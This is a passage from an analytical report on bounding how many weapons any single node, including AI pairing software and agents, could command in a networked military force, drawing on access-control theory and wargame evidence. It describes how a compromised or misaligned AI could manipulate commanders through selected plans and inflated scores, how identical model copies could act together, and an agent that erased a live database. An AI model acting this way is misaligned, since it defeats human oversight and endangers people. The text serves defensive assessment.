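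An assessor can draw a map of permitted pairings even when the pairings are unpredictable, because the map requires the potential pathways but not their sequence. CNA (2026), an American defence research organisation, uses the term *kill mesh* for a collection of many potential pathways in which algorithms work out the sequence, and cautions that these sequences may be less predictable than those of a kill chain or kill web.

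Premise 3 is therefore right about organisation charts, exercise logs and plans, but wrong about assignment rules, which also cover relationships that nobody has yet formed or planned. This wider coverage does not help with the example force so far, because its rules let any commander receive any unit and so give a figure of 100 percent. If the rules let the first commander borrow only from the second, the permitted map would show 20 units, the same number as the six-period record, and the figure would still be 20 after sixteen periods.

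## Whether a ceiling can be computed before deployment

The first commander could borrow only from the second, so his ceiling was 20 units, although nobody knew which units he would borrow or when. Knowing that rule was enough to set a ceiling in this case, contrary to premise 4 of the argument against a ceiling, which is that a ceiling requires knowing the relationships. The size of the whole force is always a ceiling, so the question is which rules allow an assessor to prove a lower one.

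Sheer numbers are no obstacle. If each of the example force's 40 armed units can go to any of the four commanders, the software can divide them in

4⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

ways. A computer checking a billion of these a second would need about 38 million years. Now suppose the rules forbid the software to give any commander more than ten units at once. About 4.7 × 10²¹ divisions are still possible, and no commander has more than ten units in any of them. The assessor can read the maximum off the rule without examining a single division.

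That cap limits how many units a commander can control at one moment, but not how many he can control over a long operation, because he can keep exchanging units, as in the six-period example. Limiting the total requires another rule. For instance, if he could receive at most two new units an hour, he could command at most 10 + 6 × 2 = 22 different units in six hours.

A cap on what one node may command gives the ceiling directly, but many assignment rules only specify who may lend a unit, appoint a deputy or take over a cell. Suppose a commander may lend his units to any partner headquarters, a partner may appoint a deputy with the same powers, and a deputy may name new partners. No rule mentions a particular missile boat or terminal, but after five or six permitted steps the terminal's user might be able to task the boat. To find the ceiling, the assessor has to work out every assignment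 that such steps could produce.

### The safety problem

Computer scientists met this difficulty in the 1970s, when many users began to share one machine. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described permissions with an *access matrix*. It has a row for every *subject*, meaning a user or program that can act, and a column for every *object*, which includes the subjects and passive things such as files. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object. In a force, the rows would be nodes and the columns would include the launchers. Here is part of such a matrix after a captain has lent one of her two launchers to a lieutenant:

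| | Launcher 1 | Launcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | own, task | own, task |
| Lieutenant | none | task |

Rights change only through commands that the system's designer has written. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The captain's loan needs one check, that the giver has "own" over a launcher, and one operation, which adds "task" over that launcher to the receiver's row.

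The *safety problem* is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not contain it before. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. An owner can always lend a right, so the answer is trivially yes unless the assessor first removes the subjects who can be trusted not to lend it. To find command reach, an assessor would remove the trusted officers, keep every node that an intruder might control, and check whether the right "task" could ever appear in the intruder's row.

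Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is *undecidable*, meaning no general method can answer it correctly for every set of commands. Their proof uses a *Turing machine*, a simplified model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a current state. At each step it writes a symbol, changes state and moves the head by one cell, according to a fixed table. Turing machines can run any program, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever enter a chosen state.

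An access matrix can represent a Turing machine's tape. Each cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which records their order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's state becomes another right, which only the subject for the cell under the head has.

Suppose the head is on the second cell, which holds X, and the table tells the machine to write Y there and move left. The matching command checks that the second subject has X and the current state, deletes both, gives that subject Y, and gives the first subject the new state. If the head moves past the last cell in use, another command creates a subject to serve as the next cell. The right that represents the chosen state leaks only if the machine enters that state, so a general method for finding leaks would also determine whether any machine ever enters a given state, which no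 general method can do.

The proof needs only checks, transfers of rights and the power to create new subjects. A mosaic force might have all three, even though no army would write its rules to imitate a computer.

The theorem does not rule out answering the question for one particular force. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the grammars of programming languages. No method can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but designers can prove that the grammars of most programming languages are unambiguous, because those grammars belong to a class for which a test exists. The designers of a mosaic force could likewise choose assignment rules from a class that can be tested.

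### Rules that have a test

Harrison and colleagues found a test for systems in which every command performs a single operation. No command can then create a subject and also give it a right, so the shortest route to a leak never needs more than one new subject. They put the length of that route at no more than

*g*(*S* + 1)(*O* + 1) + 1

steps, for *g* kinds of right, *S* subjects and *O* objects. If all 64 nodes of the example force are both subjects and objects, and "task" is the only right, the limit is 65 × 65 + 1 = 4,226 steps. Tripunitara and Li later found that the paper's proof of how hard this case is had wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, and they supplied a corrected one.

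Few real systems are this simple, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge. Even creating a file in the Unix operating system takes two operations, because the system creates the file and makes its creator the owner. A program that starts an AI agent and gives it control of two drones performs three operations.

The question can also be answered by computation if no command creates anything, because a matrix of fixed size has a finite number of possible versions. But with 64 nodes and one kind of right, the matrix has 4,096 cells and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with 1,234 digits. Harrison and colleagues showed that this case is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

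An assessor who can accept an overestimate can avoid most of that work. These commands check only that rights are present, so deleting a right never makes a new command possible. The assessor can therefore ignore all deletions, add every right that any command could add, and repeat until nothing changes. In the example force this takes at most 4,096 additions. If a command swaps launcher 1 for launcher 3, the method counts both as the captain's, so the estimate may be too high but cannot be too low.

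This model cannot express a cap such as "unless the receiver already has ten", because it cannot check that something is absent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines rules for AI agents that do include counters, and proves that no method can tell, for every such set of rules, whether the rules would ever block anything. This is true even with only two counters, if the rules can raise them, lower them and test them for zero. A method exists if counters can only rise and the rules meet some further restrictions.

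A limit on the units a commander holds at once needs a counter that falls whenever a unit goes back, unlike a limit on the missiles a node may fire during an operation, whose counter only rises. But the proof requires counters with no maximum, and the counter for units cannot exceed 40 in the example force. An assessor also does not need to predict when a cap will block a transfer, because the ceiling follows from the cap, provided that the software applies it to every transfer.

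### Agents that create other agents

An AI agent that starts other agents to do parts of its task breaks the condition that nothing creates new subjects. Nobody can create launchers during an operation, so the number of launcher columns in the matrix stays the same. But the number of rows has no obvious limit, and the undecidability proof works by adding rows. A designer could restore the condition by registering, say, 30 agent identities before deployment and having the software assign work only to those. A thirty-first agent would have to wait until an identity became free.

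Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, make the ceiling computable by limiting what agents may do to the rules. They study dataspaces, in which companies exchange data under machine-readable contracts. An agent may draft a policy, but publishing it requires an approval that only a trusted service can issue, after a person has reviewed the draft. Because agents cannot change the published rules, they can gain only the rights those rules already grant. Lee and Lee describe the result as shallow by design, because they remove the dangerous command instead of analysing it.

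Agents can still influence the person who approves. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits to a contract, each against 344,512 requests, and with no filter in place 75 of them changed what the contract allowed or required. Six edits only reclassified a data field and left the policy text unchanged. All six changed what the contract authorised, but a program that compared the old and new texts flagged none of them. A force's rules might let any commander task decoys. If an agent got a missile boat relabelled as a decoy, every commander could then task that boat, although no rule had changed. An assessor therefore has to treat the labels as part of the rules.

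*SoK* argues that the risk cannot be quantified beforehand, because predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the undecidable *halting problem*, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove several similar results in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. In one, an agent runs a harmless tool and starts a dangerous program if the tool ever finishes, so predicting the danger means predicting whether the tool will finish. They also show that for any proposed predictor, there is an agent that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Limits on memory and running time make the problem decidable but PSPACE-complete.

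These results are about what an agent will do. An assessor doesn't need to predict that to calculate a ceiling, because reach already counts every unit that would accept the agent's orders. *Bounded Agents* applies the same reasoning to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, which are a risk only if the agent has the authority to carry them out.

Orders are also easier to filter than programs. Franco and Gershenson define danger by how a program behaves, and no filter can recognise every program that behaves in a given way. An order to fire has to reach a particular launcher in a form it accepts, so a checkpoint in front of the launcher can recognise the order.

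The finding that agents can be safe separately and unsafe together applies to reach. Suppose two officers can each task ten launchers alone, and five more launchers fire only if both officers approve. An intruder at both terminals could fire 25 launchers, but adding the ceilings on each officer's reach would give only 20.

### A planner, a relay and a missile battery

In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published the take-grant model, which has a fixed set of rules for passing on rights. Its safety test takes linear time, so doubling the size of the network doubles the work. The test works even when nodes can create other nodes without limit.

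Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) represents the system as a graph with arrows for rights. A node with the *take* right over another can copy any right the other has, and a node with the *grant* right over another can give it any right of its own. Any subject can also create new nodes and give up rights.

A network contains a planning program, a relay program and a missile battery. The relay can task the battery, but the planner cannot. If the planner holds the "take" right over the relay, it can copy the relay's right to task the battery in one step.

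Now suppose that the planner has only grant over the relay. It can give rights to the relay but cannot copy any, so an inspector might conclude that the battery is safe from it. If the relay cooperates, four steps are enough to get round this:

1. The planner creates a new program, N, and has both take and grant over it.
2. The planner gives the relay the right to grant things to N.
3. The relay grants N its right to task the battery.
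4. The planner takes that right from N.

A node can gain a right that another node holds if a chain of take and grant links, pointing in any direction, joins the two, provided that every node on the chain is a subject and they cooperate. The condition is somewhat more complicated when the chain includes passive objects.

An assessor can use this to find a ceiling for every node at once by ignoring the direction of the arrows, dividing the nodes into connected groups, and counting the launchers that anyone in each group can task. Creating more programs does not change the total, because a new program joins its creator's group and brings no launchers with it. If the four commanders of the example force have no take or grant links with one another, each has a ceiling of 10. One grant link between the first and second raises both their ceilings to 20, and three links joining all four in a line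 raise everyone's to 40.

These figures assume that every node cooperates, but an intruder may control only one. Snyder also calculates the smallest number of nodes that must act, called *conspirators*. In the take case, the planner acts alone. In the grant case, the relay must carry out step 3, so an intruder must also control the relay or trick it. An assessor who can show that the relay's software would always refuse step 3 may leave the battery out of the planner's ceiling.

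The model fits military authority only loosely. A node with the grant right over another node can give it any right it holds, while an army might forbid an officer to lend a borrowed ship to a third commander. The model's ceilings would be too high for an army with such a rule. Its four rules also can't represent caps or orders that expire.

### When allies can change the rules

In a coalition, no single headquarters controls all the rules. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough's *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (2005) studies *trust management*, a form of access control in which each organisation decides who belongs to the groups it defines. One organisation can define its group by referring to another's. In the paper's example, a company's system administrator gives access to all managers and to any employee a manager chooses, and the personnel department decides who is a manager.

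In the method Li and colleagues describe, the assessor first lists which definitions nobody may add to and which nobody may remove from, and assumes that everything else can change in any way. The assessor then checks whether, after any sequence of allowed changes, everyone with access to a resource would still belong to a stated set of people. Li and colleagues call this *bounded safety*. For a launcher, it means that nobody outside the stated set could ever task it. A variant sets a maximum number of people instead of naming them.

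A computer can answer both versions quickly by treating every group that outsiders may add members to as if it already contained everybody, then working out who has access. The work grows at most with the cube of the number of policy statements, so doubling that number multiplies the work by no more than eight.

Suppose a battery accepts orders from its own commander and from anyone on an ally's liaison list. The ally can add any name to the list, so any node could come to task the battery, and it counts towards every node's ceiling. If a sender must instead be on both the ally's list and a closed roster of the force's four commanders, at most four nodes can ever task the battery, whatever the ally does. Repeating the calculation for all 40 armed units shows which units each node could come to task.

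An assessor might also want to know whether everyone who can task a battery will always hold a certain qualification, which is harder to determine. Li and colleagues call this *containment*, because one group has to stay inside another while both may change. A fast method exists for the simplest policies. If the rules can require membership of two groups at once, as the closed roster does, the problem becomes *coNP-complete*, and as with the NP-hard scheduling problems, nobody knows a fast method for every case. The ceiling can still be computed quickly for all the policies Li and colleagues consider.

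Their restrictions on change are fixed in advance and cannot depend on the state of the system, so they cannot represent a rule that lets a lieutenant take over only while his captain is out of contact. The assessor would have to assume that the lieutenant can take over at any time, which gives a safe but higher ceiling.

### Delegation that can only narrow

A designer can limit what chains of delegation do by forbidding nodes to pass on more than they have. Let *K*₀ be the set of units that a commander may task, *K*₁ the set he passes to a program, and *K*₂ the set that the program passes to another. The rule requires

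*K*₂ ⊆ *K*₁ ⊆ *K*₀,

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". No single step can add a unit, so a chain of any length cannot add one either. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this for AI programs that hand work to one another. The same principle works for creation. Lecture slides from UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) call a creation rule *attenuating* if, among other things, the new subject gets no rights that its creator does not also get. Sandhu, in *The Schematic Protection Model*, analysed systems with rules of this kind. Under such rules, an agent can start a thousand sub-agents without adding one launcher to the total it began with.

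Under narrowing, a relay acting for the planner may use only the authority that both of them have. The planner cannot task the battery, so the relay rejects its request to do so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) presents narrowing as a remedy for the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program into misusing its greater authority. In its design, the policy language cannot express an increase in authority, so nobody can write a rule that allows one by mistake. If the planner's request arrives without its origin, however, the relay will apply its own authority.

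Ammunition has to be counted differently from launchers. If 100 sub-agents can use a commander's ten launchers, there are still only ten launchers, but if each sub-agent inherits an allowance of five missiles, their allowances total 500. The theorem in *Bounded Agents* does not limit this total, because it compares each agent only with the one above it in a single chain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) limits it by adding a condition that the sub-agents' combined allowances must fit within what their parent has left.

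Narrowing limits what a node can pass down but not what it can collect. If each of the four commanders delegates his ten units to the same liaison program, the program can task all 40, even though no commander has passed on more authority than he holds. An assessor has to combine the grants a node could receive from every source, or the rules have to cap the total.

Working systems lag behind the theory. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), no widely deployed authorization system completely solves delegation between autonomous agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic credentials that stop later delegations from widening a grant. However, an AI model may still choose the scope of the first grant, which can be broader than necessary even if no later delegation widens it.

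### From recorded rights to accepted orders

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. If the rules include caps, narrow authority with every delegation or belong to another class for which a test exists, an assessor can prove a ceiling without knowing which relationships will form. The premise is nearly true for a force whose nodes can create other nodes and rearrange authority without such limits. Even when a ceiling can be proved, it may be unhelpful, as it is for the example force when lending is unrestricted.

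The theorems are about rights recorded in a system, whereas command reach depends on the orders that crews and machines accept. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, set out what has to hold for a ceiling on recorded rights to limit real effects. They consider AI agents that acquire new tools, memories and sub-agents after a user has authorised them. They prove that such an agent cannot exceed the ceilings that users have set, provided that four conditions hold:

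- Every action that matters passes through a monitor. A battery crew that also fires on a spoken order from a familiar officer breaks this condition.
- No action does more than the monitor can see in the request. Requests in DARPA's marketplace could break this condition, because they leave the choice of weapon to the supplier.
- Delegation can only narrow authority.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

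These conditions are practical, and no theorem can guarantee them. Zhang and Zhang also separate the ceiling from whether the agent is still the one the user authorised. If an update replaced a planning program's model without changing which launchers it may task, the ceiling would still hold, but the commander would have authorised a program that no longer exists. Zhang and Zhang would suspend the grant of authority if the user had not agreed in advance to that kind of update.

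The proofs also leave out influence, such as the effect of false tracks from a hijacked sensor. Lee and Lee warn against treating their theorem as a guarantee for the whole system, because it covers only the smaller part of the problem.

An assessor also has to translate the military's rules into a form that a computer can test. Doctrine is written in prose, and headquarters can disagree about what a term such as tactical control allows, so the assessor has to choose one reading before building the matrix. If a battery's crew follows a different reading, the proof is still correct, but its ceiling does not apply to that battery.

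## The reach of the software that makes the pairings

An assessor who listed every officer, launcher and relay but left out the pairing software would miss the node that takes part in every task. In the navy captain's group, the software can see all 14 armed units in contact with her, collects their bids and decides which plans appear on her screen. Its command reach depends on whether those units would accept an order from it. Clark and colleagues expect that to change as commanders trust the software more and let it send orders in place of their staff.

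### From proposing plans to sending orders

While the staff send the orders, the software's reach can be zero. Suppose each unit acts only on orders digitally signed by a staff officer, who keeps the signing key on a separate device. An intruder who controlled the software could fill the captain's screen with bad plans, but no launcher would fire until an officer signed an order. If the officer instead keeps the key on the computer that runs the software, the intruder can sign orders too, and the software's reach is 14, although the rules give it no authority.

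Once the software sends orders itself, its reach depends on what each unit checks before acting. The captain has put nine of her 14 units in the tasking pool.

| What a unit requires before it acts | Software's reach |
|---|---|
| A valid signature, which the software can make | 14 |
| The signature, and the captain's own record that the unit is in the pool | 9 |
| The signature, and the captain's approval of that order | 0 |

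The second row holds only if the software cannot edit the captain's record. The third holds only if she approves the exact order that the units receive. If she reads the plan on a screen that the software controls, an intruder can show her one plan and send the units another.

Even with a reach of zero, the software has a lot of influence, because the captain chooses only from the plans it shows her. Suppose the attack on the radar needs three of the nine available units. They can form

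(9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84

different groups, and the wargame software offered players three plans at a time. If an intruder wanted to draw a particular missile boat away from its post, 28 of the 84 groups would include that boat. He could offer three plausible plans that all used it, and the boat would leave whichever one the captain picked.

Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI redistributes mental work across people, data and tools, so commanders spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. An intruder in the software would control how that information is assembled, a task the captain no longer does herself.

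The software's influence through her extends only to units that would accept her orders, so an assessor could record a reach of zero for the software and an influence over at most 14 units.

### Whether commanders would refuse a bad plan

Players in the CSBA wargames quickly accepted the software and most of what it proposed. They would consider unfamiliar combinations of units but did not always approve them. A player who disliked all three plans the software offered could not write another.

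Each plan also came with a *figure of merit*, a single number that combined the units' effectiveness against the enemy with how closely the plan met the player's order. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a true measure of what the force could do, yet the teams focused on it when choosing a plan. An intruder who could raise one plan's number might therefore be able to influence the choice without hiding the other plans.

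Players could change their estimate of the enemy, their priorities or their preference for crewed units, then see how the proposals changed. Clark and colleagues believe this reinforced players' trust. Changing the inputs is a reasonable way to learn how a program normally behaves, but it would probably not expose one that misbehaved only in a rare situation.

Some players wanted to know how a proposed group of units would operate, but the game software did not provide this information. Clark and colleagues suggest that a real system should explain its plans. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, doubt that such explanations are enough for military accountability, because knowing which data a program weighted most heavily does not show whether the action is right. A compromised program could also produce a convincing explanation for a bad plan.

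The games are weak evidence about real commanders, because the descriptions of the units were simplified and nobody would die if a player approved a bad plan. Clark and colleagues do not count the plans that players rejected, and they did not test whether players would notice when the software was wrong. Players may have accepted most proposals because most were good.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran a better-controlled experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They gave 236 cadets a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendation was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some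 university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier trials, a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the rates when the AI was wrong, which were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. An assessor worried about hijacked software should use the second pair of figures.

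Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). A compromised program that had passed the military's tests would also be described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A program that behaved well for months would therefore be more likely to get a bad plan approved.

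The study classed 44 percent of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct advice, but this is weak evidence of distrust, because the category covers people who kept their first answer for any reason. The cadets' task was also much easier to check than the captain's, because they could compare the aircraft's tail with a guide, and no guide can show the captain the right plan.

The US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, held in September 2025, came closer to her job. American, Canadian and British operators and several AI tools planned how to handle problems such as protecting a disabled warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's proposals were viable. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who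 had been sceptical, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and said this had increased her trust.

It is sensible to accept plans from the better planner, but an officer whose own plans fail about half the time may struggle to recognise a bad one, especially if the mistake is small. According to Breaking Defense (2025), an official described errors in AI-written plans as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

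The gap between 48 and 97 percent would probably be smaller in an experienced headquarters. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) quotes Col. John Ohlund, the officer in charge, as explaining that the designers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under time pressure. The operators also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

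The war against Iran is the closest example of pairing software in combat. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the system helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

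Former officials told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. None of these accounts gives the share of Maven's suggestions that commanders rejected, so nobody can tell from the number of strikes how much influence the software had.

A staff can reduce that influence by making the plans itself. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a headquarters that used AI for other work, while its plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map with the commander. The staff did not use AI to authorise fire or sign orders. The software could still have given them wrong information about the enemy, but it could not determine which plans they considered.

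### Units that lie in their bids

Uncompromised software can also make bad pairings if it receives false bids. Economists' remedy for bidders who lie for gain is the *second-price auction*, in which the lowest bidder wins the task but receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. If two drones bid their true costs of 3 and 5, the first wins and receives 5. Bidding 4 would not earn it any more, and bidding 6 would lose it the task, so it has no reason to lie.

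The remedy does not work on a hijacked drone, because the intruder does not care what the drone earns. He can bid zero, win the task and leave it undone. Researchers working on fault-tolerant task allocation therefore use other defences. The software can check a bid against independent data, for instance by comparing a drone's claimed arrival time with its position on another unit's radar. It can also give less weight to units that have failed before, or send two units to an important task. These defences take up time or units. They may also confuse a hijacked drone with a damaged one that bids honestly but keeps failing.

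In an auction without an auctioneer, a hijacked unit can also send different bids to different neighbours, so that they disagree about who has won. A classic result in computer science is that if messages carry no signatures, a group can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest. Ten units could therefore tolerate three dishonest ones. Signed messages make agreement easier, because a unit that sends two conflicting bids leaves proof of it.

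These defences do not help if the auctioneer is compromised. If the units sign their bids and keep copies, a separate program can rerun the auction and compare the winners, which at least shows whether the pairing software followed its own method.

### One model in every cell

Clark and colleagues would put a copy of the pairing software in each cell of the force, so that a cell could keep planning after jamming cut it off. This seems to divide control. If the example force has four cells of ten armed units, and each copy can send orders only within its own cell, each copy has a reach of ten units, or 25 percent of the force.

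The opposing argument is that four copies of one model are one node with a reach of 40. The right count depends on how the software goes wrong. An assessor should treat copies as one node whenever a single event can compromise all of them.

An intruder who breaks into the computer in one cell changes one copy of the software, which has a reach of ten, unless he can also get into the other cells through the data they exchange whenever a link returns. If he instead tampers with an update before the military distributes it, he may control all four copies. The office that approves updates is then a node with a reach of 40, even if it is thousands of miles from the battle.

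A misaligned model is harder to contain than an intruder, because every copy has the same aims from the start. The copies could act together without communicating, since each could react in the same way to the same date or event. Cutting the links between cells can stop an intruder from spreading but would not stop this. Annett and Giordano use the term "insubordination by algorithm" for a system doing something that nobody programmed or expected and exceeding its command intent. If the cells share a model, this could happen in all of them.

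An ordinary programming error is an intermediate case, because all four copies contain it but they face different situations. An error that appears only in heavy rain affects only the cells where it is raining heavily.

To see what sharing a model changes, suppose that each program has a 5 percent chance of being compromised over a campaign, that four different programs would fail independently, and that a compromise of a shared model would affect every copy.

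| | Four different programs | Four copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 18.5 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that all four are compromised | 1 in 160,000 | 5 percent |
| Average number of armed units an intruder gains | 2 | 2 |

The average is the same in both designs, so an assessor who estimated only the average could not tell them apart. A compromise is less likely with the shared model, but it affects the whole force. If the assessor assumes that at most one compromise happens at a time, it can affect up to 10 units with the different programs and up to 40 with the shared model.

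Sharing a model also has advantages, because engineers can correct a mistake once for everybody. Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, describes an earlier DASH experiment in which a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. Two companies in the experiment each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, far more than a staff could read. Identical copies may also be better at predicting one another's plans, which matters because cells have to guess what the others are doing while they are out of contact.

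Programs bought from different companies may still fail together, because the companies may have adapted the same underlying model or trained on the same exercise data. When estimating the most that one compromised node could command, the safe assumption is that programs with a common model, supplier or update channel form one node until someone shows that a single event could not compromise them all.

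### Maven, Agent Network and the Army's data layer

The Pentagon is moving many commands onto the same software, Maven. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. Stanley says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The number of users suggests how many staffs a tampered update could mislead at once, but it does not measure Maven's reach, since most users probably cannot order a strike and the launchers do not necessarily accept orders from the platform.

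Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is responsible for those updates. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. The office in charge had recently been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order to replace the term "AI", and had removed most of its senior positions from its website.

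In June 2026 the same office, then called the Chief Digital and AI Office, launched Agent Network with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

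If that is accurate, Agent Network has a command reach of zero. An assessor could test this by checking whether any password or key the agents hold would let them write to a system that sends orders. The agents could still influence a commander's decision, because a commander who receives a few options within seconds does not see the ones they left out.

The critics in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* raise different concerns. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, has argued that language models inevitably make things up when a task needs more computation than they can perform. That limit matters less if an agent can hand its calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, worries more about a confident agent with no limits, no activity log and no person responsible for it. He mentions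 a company whose agent erased a live database.

A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices were beginning to deploy software agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. An assessor needs a complete list of nodes to prove a limit on what one compromised node could command, so an unregistered agent that can send orders could invalidate the proof.

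The Army has chosen to share a different layer of software between its two test divisions. Their common data layer is Anduril's Lattice, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, but each division can have its own applications on top of it.

A data layer carries information between programs and need not choose any pairings. An intruder in it, like one in a relay, therefore cannot forge orders if each howitzer crew checks the sender. He could still change the target locations that officers see, and if both divisions share the layer, he might be able to do so in both. If the layer also verifies senders, the crews' check depends on software the intruder controls. He could then forge orders to every howitzer that receives them through the layer.

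## Enforcing a ceiling while the force operates

A proof that no commander can task more than ten launchers no longer holds once a launcher fires on an order that the rules forbid. Something in the field has to keep refusing such orders while the enemy jams radios, commanders die and engineers send out updates.

The best place to block an order that breaks the rules is the armed unit itself. If only the pairing software applies the rules, an intruder in that software can bypass them and command every launcher. If each launcher's own computer applies them, the intruder has to break into the launchers one by one, gaining one weapon each time.

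Designers can enforce a ceiling with closed tasking pools, a cap on the units a commander holds at once, orders that expire, a weapons-release check made outside the tasking system, or a limit on how fast units change hands. These methods give different ceilings in the example force of four commanders, 20 sensors and 40 armed units. Each reduces the flexibility that makes a mosaic force attractive.

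### Closed tasking pools

A closed pool is a tasking pool that nobody can enlarge during the operation. Before deployment, engineers load each armed unit with only the key that verifies its own commander's signature. The unit ignores orders signed by anyone else, and nobody in the field has the equipment to load a new key.

Each commander's ceiling is then ten units. It holds for an afternoon or a whole campaign, because no unit changes hands. An assessor can confirm it by reading the 40 units' key lists, without studying the pairing software.

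The price is flexibility. If any sensor can guide any weapon, the force has

20 × 40 = 800

possible sensor-weapon pairs. If each commander's five sensors serve only his own ten weapons, it has

4 × (5 × 10) = 200.

The missing 600 include every case in which one commander's drone finds a target next to another commander's launcher.

Designers can avoid much of this loss by closing the weapon pools and leaving the sensors open. This restores all 800 pairs and keeps each commander's reach at ten, but a hijacked sensor could mislead four commanders instead of one. Commanders also still cannot combine weapons from different pools. Splitting forty units into four closed pools of ten reduces the number of possible three-unit teams from 9,880 to 480.

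When the commander of a closed pool dies, nobody else can task his ten units. A standby officer who commands nothing else could hold a second key. No officer's reach would exceed ten, but the defenders would have twice as many terminals to guard. Someone must also be able to replace a stolen key, which requires a computer that can load keys into all 40 units and therefore has a reach of 40. Keeping that computer at a home base with no network connection protects it, but a stolen key then stays valid until the units return.

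### A cap on units held at once

A cap lets units move between commanders but limits how many each commander has at one time. A program, called here the *assignment register*, has to keep the count. When the pairing software tries to move a launcher to the first commander, the register checks that he has fewer than ten units. If so, it issues a signed certificate naming him as the launcher's commander. The launcher accepts orders only from the officer named on its latest certificate.

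His ceiling is then ten units at any moment, though not over a long operation, since he can still exchange them.

With four commanders and 40 units, every commander is already full under a cap of ten, so no unit can be moved to another commander, even if its own commander dies. With *m* commanders, the cap must be at least 40/(*m* − 1), rounded up, for the survivors to take over all the units of one who dies.

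| Commanders | Smallest cap that allows for losing one | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 units | 35 percent |
| 5 | 10 units | 25 percent |
| 8 | 6 units | 15 percent |

A mosaic force can be safer than a fixed one in this respect. If each unit permanently obeyed two of the four commanders, each commander would reach 20 units on average. If authority moves only when a commander is lost, the force has the same protection and no commander reaches more than 14 units. This advantage disappears if the survivors cannot contact the register, because units cannot be reassigned without new certificates.

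Jamming can also break the count. Suppose the network splits, leaving a copy of the register on each side, and the first commander can still reach both. He holds six units. Each copy would allow him four more, so together they could raise his total to 14. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the remaining four units between the copies beforehand, so that each can assign him at most two. His total then cannot exceed ten, but a copy that has assigned its two must reject a request for a third even if the other copy has assigned none.

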